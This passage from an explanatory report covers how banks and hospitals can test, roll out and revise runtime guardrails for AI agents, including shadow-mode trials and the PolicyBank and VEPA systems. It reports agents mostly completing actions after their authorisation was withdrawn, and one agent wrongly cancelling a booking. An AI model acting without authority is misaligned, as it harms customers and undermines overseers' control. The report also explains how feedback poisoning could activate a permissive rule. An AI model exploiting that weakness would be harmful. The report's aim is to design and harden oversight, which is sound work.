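The first draft corrects the decision on the payment to the builder but breaks two decisions that were correct, on the rent and on the landlord's new account. The second draft counts only payments to other people, leaves out payments that were returned, and adds up the rest across all of the customer's accounts. It decides all five transfers correctly, and the bank can keep the five transfers as permanent tests.

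The list of differences would not have revealed the problem with the savings account, because T1 and the first draft both allow that transfer. Someone had to think of that case, since a comparison shows only what a change does and can't show which missed cases remain.

The comparison also has to recalculate the totals under the new rule, or it will overstate the reviewers' extra work. Suppose a customer sent $6,000, $6,000 and $3,000 to other people on the same day. All three payments went through without approval in the old log, so a simple replay reaches $15,000 and marks the last one for approval. Under the new rule, an employee would have had to approve or refuse the second payment. An approved payment would not count towards the total, and a refused one would never have left the account, so the last payment would bring the total to only $9,000 and go through.

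### A trial on live requests

Old requests can't show whether the new rule receives the right data today. The bank can find out with a trial in which the guardrail works out the new rule's decision for every live request and records it, while only the old rules take effect. Engineers call this shadow mode. Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026), in *VeriWeave Govern*, present a guardrail for company agents and recommend four stages for introducing one:

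1. Record the agents' proposed actions without blocking any.
2. Compute decisions in shadow mode, and have staff examine those that differ from current practice.
3. Enforce the rules for actions that staff understand well, and send doubtful ones to a person.
4. Enforce them more widely once staff understand the changed decisions, the reviewers' workload and any incidents.

For the daily total, the first stage might reveal that the record omits payments made through the bank's app. The second shows how much work the rule creates for reviewers. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues warn that teams with too many cases may bypass the guardrail or approve requests mechanically, so the bank should hire reviewers or narrow the rule before activating the change. The trial should include the end of a month, when many customers pay rent and wages.

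Shadow mode can't show how people and agents react to the rule, because the rule doesn't delay anything yet. After activation, some customers may spread payments over two days, and an agent may try other routes. The bank should watch the first few weeks closely.

The totals also need correct starting values. If the bank activates the rule at noon with every total at zero, a customer who sent $9,000 at 11 am can send another $9,000 at 1 pm. The bank already tracks these totals during the trial, so it can carry them over.

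Finally, the bank should keep the previous rule set, with its lists and settings, so it can undo the change. It should decide in advance when to do that, for example if customers wait more than two hours for approval. Restoring T1 alone reopens the gap, so the bank might instead exempt the payments that cause the delays. If a faulty change allowed harmful payments, restoring the old rules won't recover the money, so staff will need to find every payment that went out while the faulty rules were active.

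### Policy versions and start dates

The guardrail of Mohsenzadegan and colleagues makes that search possible by recording a fingerprint of the rule set with each decision, along with the time, the evidence and the reasons. An auditor can then repeat an old decision under the rules that applied when the guardrail made it. Suppose the bank's limit on daily totals takes effect on 1 July, and in August an auditor examines two $6,000 transfers from 28 June. The June rules allowed both transfers, but the second would break the July rules. The auditor needs the June rules to judge whether the guardrail decided correctly, and the July rules to see how it would treat the same customer's payments now.

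A start date on each version also lets staff write and test a new rule when they learn of it, without enforcing it before it applies. The researchers' test cases include duties under the EU's AI Act that apply only from December 2027, because a regulation of July 2026 changed the timetable. A guardrail that enforced these duties on publication could refuse lawful actions for more than a year.

In a test with 60,000 artificial cases, the full system wrongly allowed none. Without its handling of policy versions over time, it wrongly allowed 6.65%, and its accuracy fell from 98.9% to 91.6%. The correct answers came from much the same logic as the system uses, and the researchers chose how many cases involved a change of policy. The test therefore shows that this component works in cases designed to need it, but it doesn't show how often a bank would have such cases.

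### When a rule changes between plan and action

An agent may read the rules, spend several seconds planning or an hour waiting for an approval, and act after the rules have changed. Suppose an employee approves a $12,000 payment to a new payee at 11:58. At noon, the bank begins to require two approvals for such payments. If the guardrail checks the payment at 11:59 and the payment system executes it at 12:01, the money leaves with only one approval. The guardrail has to check again when the payment becomes final, and the rules and facts it uses must not change until the payment is complete.

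The agent is unlikely to notice the change on its own. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) gave five models 18 tasks in which an authorisation changed while they worked. When nothing alerted them, the models mostly completed the action without authority, even when their own tools could have revealed the change.

*When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026) tests two kinds of final check. The strict mode rejects an action if anything the agent relied on has changed. The compatible mode tests the same action against the current rules and facts, and accepts it if it still qualifies. Many changes are harmless, so the strict mode can reject actions that still qualify. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and Yao, 2026) gives the example of a data file whose version number can rise because of a routine audit entry or a failed safety check. A check on the version number stops the agent's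 action in both cases, while a check on whether the file is still eligible stops it only after the failed safety check.

He and Yu simulated a purchasing department with stock records, vendor certificates, spending rules and manager approvals. When certificates or rules changed during 20% of transactions, the strict mode completed 80.1% of all transactions and the compatible mode completed 92.8%. The compatible mode completed about 64% of the transactions that the strict mode rejected. The checks added an average of 3.22 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with the 1.4 seconds that a simulated agent spent reasoning.

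He and Yu report that neither mode accepted an invalid action, but one of their examples contradicts this. While an agent prepares an order for 60 units, existing commitments rise from 20 to 45 and the cap falls from 100 to 80. He and Yu count the compatible mode's acceptance of the order as correct because, they write, 60 + 45 ≤ 80. The sum is 105, so the mode should have rejected the order. This may be a misprint, or the test may have counted a wrong decision as correct, and someone should repeat the test before a bank relies on the result.

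*Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that an outdated plan can still pass when a guardrail rechecks each action separately. For example, suppose a doctor prescribes six weekly injections, and after the second one the hospital shortens the maximum course to four weeks. If the guardrail checks only the dose of each injection, the agent will still order all six. When the protocol changes, the hospital has to check unfinished plans as well as new orders.

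### PolicyBank: learning from corrections

So far, people have worked out every repair. Choi and colleagues wanted to know whether an agent could work out what a flawed policy really requires from a developer's corrections. They looked for airline and retail tasks in the τ²-Bench family that four leading models consistently failed, and in which the answer key contradicted the written policy. They treated the answer key as the true requirement. This gave them four gaps in three classes:

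| Class | Written policy | Answer key |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous scope | Insurance covers cancellation for "health or weather reasons" | It also covers other reasons, such as a work conflict |
| Missing exception | A customer can exchange an item only for a different version of the product | A customer whose item arrived broken can have an identical one |
| False dependency | A customer with a delayed flight gets compensation when changing or cancelling the booking | An eligible customer gets compensation either way |

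The fourth gap is another missing exception. The policy forbids changing a flight's destination, but the answer key allows a switch between two New York airports.

The gaps affected ten original tasks. For each, the researchers wrote three *sister tasks*: a simpler version, one with a different customer or product, and one with added complications. An agent that has only memorised the original answer should fail when the customer or product changes. The 30 sister tasks came immediately after their originals, so the test measured whether one correction was enough.

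PolicyBank is a memory with an entry for each thing a tool can do, such as cancelling an insured booking. An entry lists when it applies, what the agent must check, who is eligible and what to do. After each task, a second model reads the conversation and the developer's feedback, then adds an entry, revises one or leaves the memory unchanged. The feedback says whether the task succeeded and what should have happened. These are the results for Gemini 3 Pro on the airline's sister tasks:

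| Method | Success in a single attempt | Success in all four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 1% | 0% |
| Synapse, which stores successful examples | 2% | 0% |
| Agent Workflow Memory, which stores successful procedures | 1% | 0% |
| ReasoningBank, which also learns from failures | 23% | 10% |
| PolicyBank, told only pass or fail | 31% | 0% |
| PolicyBank, with explanations | 74% | 48% |
| Correct clarification written by a person (the "human oracle") | 90% | 87% |

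The paper's headline claim that PolicyBank closes up to 82% of the gap to the human oracle comes from dividing PolicyBank's 74% by the oracle's 90%. On the stricter measure, PolicyBank's 48% is only about 55% of the oracle's 87%. The claim that earlier memory methods had near-zero success holds only for Synapse and Agent Workflow Memory in this setting. With Claude Opus 4.5 or on the retail tasks, the three earlier methods succeeded in 27% to 64% of single attempts, compared with 72% to 83% for PolicyBank.

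Explanations accounted for most of the difference. When a developer only marks a task "failed", the second model has to guess which clause was wrong. A bank that collects only approvals and refusals from its reviewers would have the same problem, so it should also ask them for their reasons.

With PolicyBank, average success on the original tasks rose slightly for both models in both domains. But the paper describes one regression. After learning that the insurance covered more than health and weather, the agent cancelled a booking for a customer whose reason didn't qualify. Feedback on that task led to a narrower entry, but in a live system the wrong cancellation would already have happened. Replaying old cases before activating the broader entry could have revealed the problem if one of them resembled this booking.

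PolicyBank changes how the agent interprets its policy but does not enforce anything, so the agent can still fail to look up an entry or misapply it. Before a guardrail could use a revised entry, someone would have to turn the entry into a rule and put it through the same comparison and trial as the daily total.

### VEPA: rules that change with feedback

Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *VEPA*, automate more of the repair by letting a language model propose changes to executable rules. The guardrail first converts each action into a *typed event*, a record with eight fields: actor, action, data, recipient, purpose, authorisation, context and tool. Each field takes its values from fixed lists. The data might be public or confidential, for example, and the recipient internal or external. A rule combines conditions on these fields with a decision to allow or refuse. After a round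 of feedback, the model can propose five kinds of edit:

| Edit | Example for the records agent |
|---|---|
| Add | Refuse to send confidential data to an outside recipient |
| Delete | Remove a rule that another rule makes unnecessary |
| Rewrite | Limit the refusal to messages without the patient's consent |
| Split | Replace a ban on all outside messages with a rule that refuses test results and one that allows appointment times |
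| Merge | Combine separate refusals for insurers and employers |

Ordinary software rejects a proposal if a rule uses an unknown field or value, or if two rules conflict. Let *C* be the past events that the old rules decided correctly according to feedback, each paired with its right decision *y*:

> Rules *r* and *r*′ conflict ⇔ their decisions differ and at least one possible event *e* matches both
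>
> Regressions = {(*e*, *y*) in *C* : Old(*e*) = *y* and New(*e*) ≠ *y*}

The software rules out conflicts for every event that the fields can describe, but it counts regressions only in *C*, and it can accept a candidate that causes some. Each candidate gets one score for repairing known failures and another for preserving known correct decisions. The system considers up to 30 candidates per update and keeps those that no other candidate beats on both scores. It then chooses the one whose lower score is highest. For example, a candidate with 0.80 for repair and 0.85 for preservation would beat one with 0.50 and 0.95. A hospital might prefer the second candidate if regressions could injure patients.

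A new rule takes effect only after enough feedback supports it. The researchers estimate the rule's error rate from the confirming and contradicting cases, and activate the rule when the median estimate is at most 5%. With *s* confirming cases and no contradictions, the calculation is:

> median error rate = 1 − 0.5^(1/(*s* + 1))

This gives 5.2% for 12 cases and 4.8% for 13, so a rule needs at least 13 confirming cases. It needs about 32 if there is one contradiction and about 51 if there are two. If contradictions accumulate later, the rule becomes inactive again.

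Thirteen cases are fairly weak evidence. Under the same model, there is a 49% chance that the true error rate exceeds 5%, and reducing that chance to 5% would take 58 cases. Some of the 13 may also be cases the language model used to devise the rule, which would make the rule look more reliable than it is. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest counting only later feedback. For a rare but serious danger, however, even 13 confirmed cases are too many to require. A hospital that already knows warfarin and ibuprofen are dangerous together should block the combination without waiting for them.

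The researchers tested VEPA on recorded agent sessions from three safety benchmarks. They measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed violations and wrongful refusals. VEPA reached 0.81 on ASSEBench-Safety and 0.76 on ATBench, which was 0.02 and 0.09 above the best alternative. By the last round, its active rules decided about 80% of events in ASSEBench-Safety, 88% in ATBench and 89% in ASSEBench-Security. These F1 scores leave out events that no active rule covered. The next table combines all three benchmarks and compares VEPA with two guardrails in which a language model consults written notes from earlier feedback:

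| | VEPA | LiSA | AGrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, with feedback on half the events | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| F1, with feedback on 5% of events | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| F1, with a tenth of the feedback wrong | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Correct decisions that later became wrong | 3.8% | 8.5% | 7.5% |

VEPA has the best result in every row. It still made about one in 26 correct decisions wrong, which would be far too many for a bank that handles 50,000 transfers a day. Removing the software that rejects faulty and conflicting rules lowered F1 by 0.13, compared with 0.03 for removing the evidence requirement.

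VEPA could not have learned the daily total because its rules can test only whether a field's value is on a list. They can't add up amounts or refer to earlier events unless someone supplies a field such as "daily total over the limit". They also can't send an action to a person. A language model fills in any fields that the system can't read directly from the tool call. If the model labels an outside recipient as internal, the rules will give the wrong answer every time. When a fact is missing, the value "unknown" satisfies the condition "not external" unless the rule excludes it.

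### Approval of changes and unreliable feedback

Both systems depend on feedback that states the true requirement. In PolicyBank's test, the compensation gap involves the same two answer keys from which Sierra later removed the certificates. For those tasks, the written policy may have been right and the supposed requirement an annotator's mistake. The experiment still shows that an agent can learn from corrections, but also that it will learn a mistaken one just as readily. The researchers also clarify the insurance rule inconsistently. In one place, the insurance covers unforeseen circumstances, and in another it covers any reason the customer gives.

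For each change, a bank or hospital should therefore name a person who can state the requirement and a second person who checks the rule. It should also consider who benefits:

| Change | Who states the requirement | Who checks the rule | Who shouldn't decide alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a daily total to T1 | Head of fraud prevention | A programmer who didn't write it | The manager whose budget pays for reviewers |
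| Raise a maximum dose in R3 | A pharmacist and a senior doctor | Another pharmacist, using sample orders | The doctor whose order R3 refused |
| Let carers read records under R1 | The privacy officer | A programmer and a member of the ward staff | The manager who handles carers' complaints |

Mohsenzadegan and colleagues recommend that a second person approve changes to the rules even when all the tests and documents are in order. Their own evaluation gives a reason for this. The developers labelled 150 invented cases based on EU and Austrian law, and two people then judged the cases independently. The two agreed with each other on every case but with the developers on only 120. In each of the other 30, the developers wanted a human review and the independent judges would have allowed the action. Two judges can't settle what the law requires, but if the developers were wrong, they made the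 same kind of error each time, and more checking by the same developers might not have revealed it.

An emergency may leave no time for two people to approve a rule change. The bank could let one employee block a type of payment at once and have a colleague review the block the next morning. A hospital can't assume that a stricter rule is safer, so it should have a doctor and a pharmacist on call who can approve an urgent change together.

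Self-interest can distort feedback without anyone lying, as when TD Bank's managers allowed countries to be removed from the high-risk list but not added to it. Customers complain mostly about refusals and delays, so a system that learns from complaints will receive many examples of actions it should have allowed and few of actions it should have blocked.

Nguyen and colleagues tested a milder problem by reversing a tenth of the labels at random. VEPA's F1 fell from 0.86 to 0.81, still higher than the alternatives, although AGrail's fell by only 0.01. In another test, they placed the false labels only among attacks that hide instructions in the material an agent reads. VEPA scored 0.83, against 0.81 for the best alternative. This score covers all types of event, so it could mask a larger loss on the attacks themselves.

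Deliberate manipulation could be worse, because 13 consistent labels can activate a rule. A dishonest employee could mark 13 refused payments to accomplices as legitimate, and the system would count each as separate evidence. If no active rule contradicted them, similar payments could then go through automatically. The bank can make this harder by counting how many different people support a rule and by requiring stronger evidence for rules that allow payments, which VEPA's settings permit. It should also have investigators label a random sample of allowed and refused payments, so that the evidence doesn't depend on who chooses to complain.
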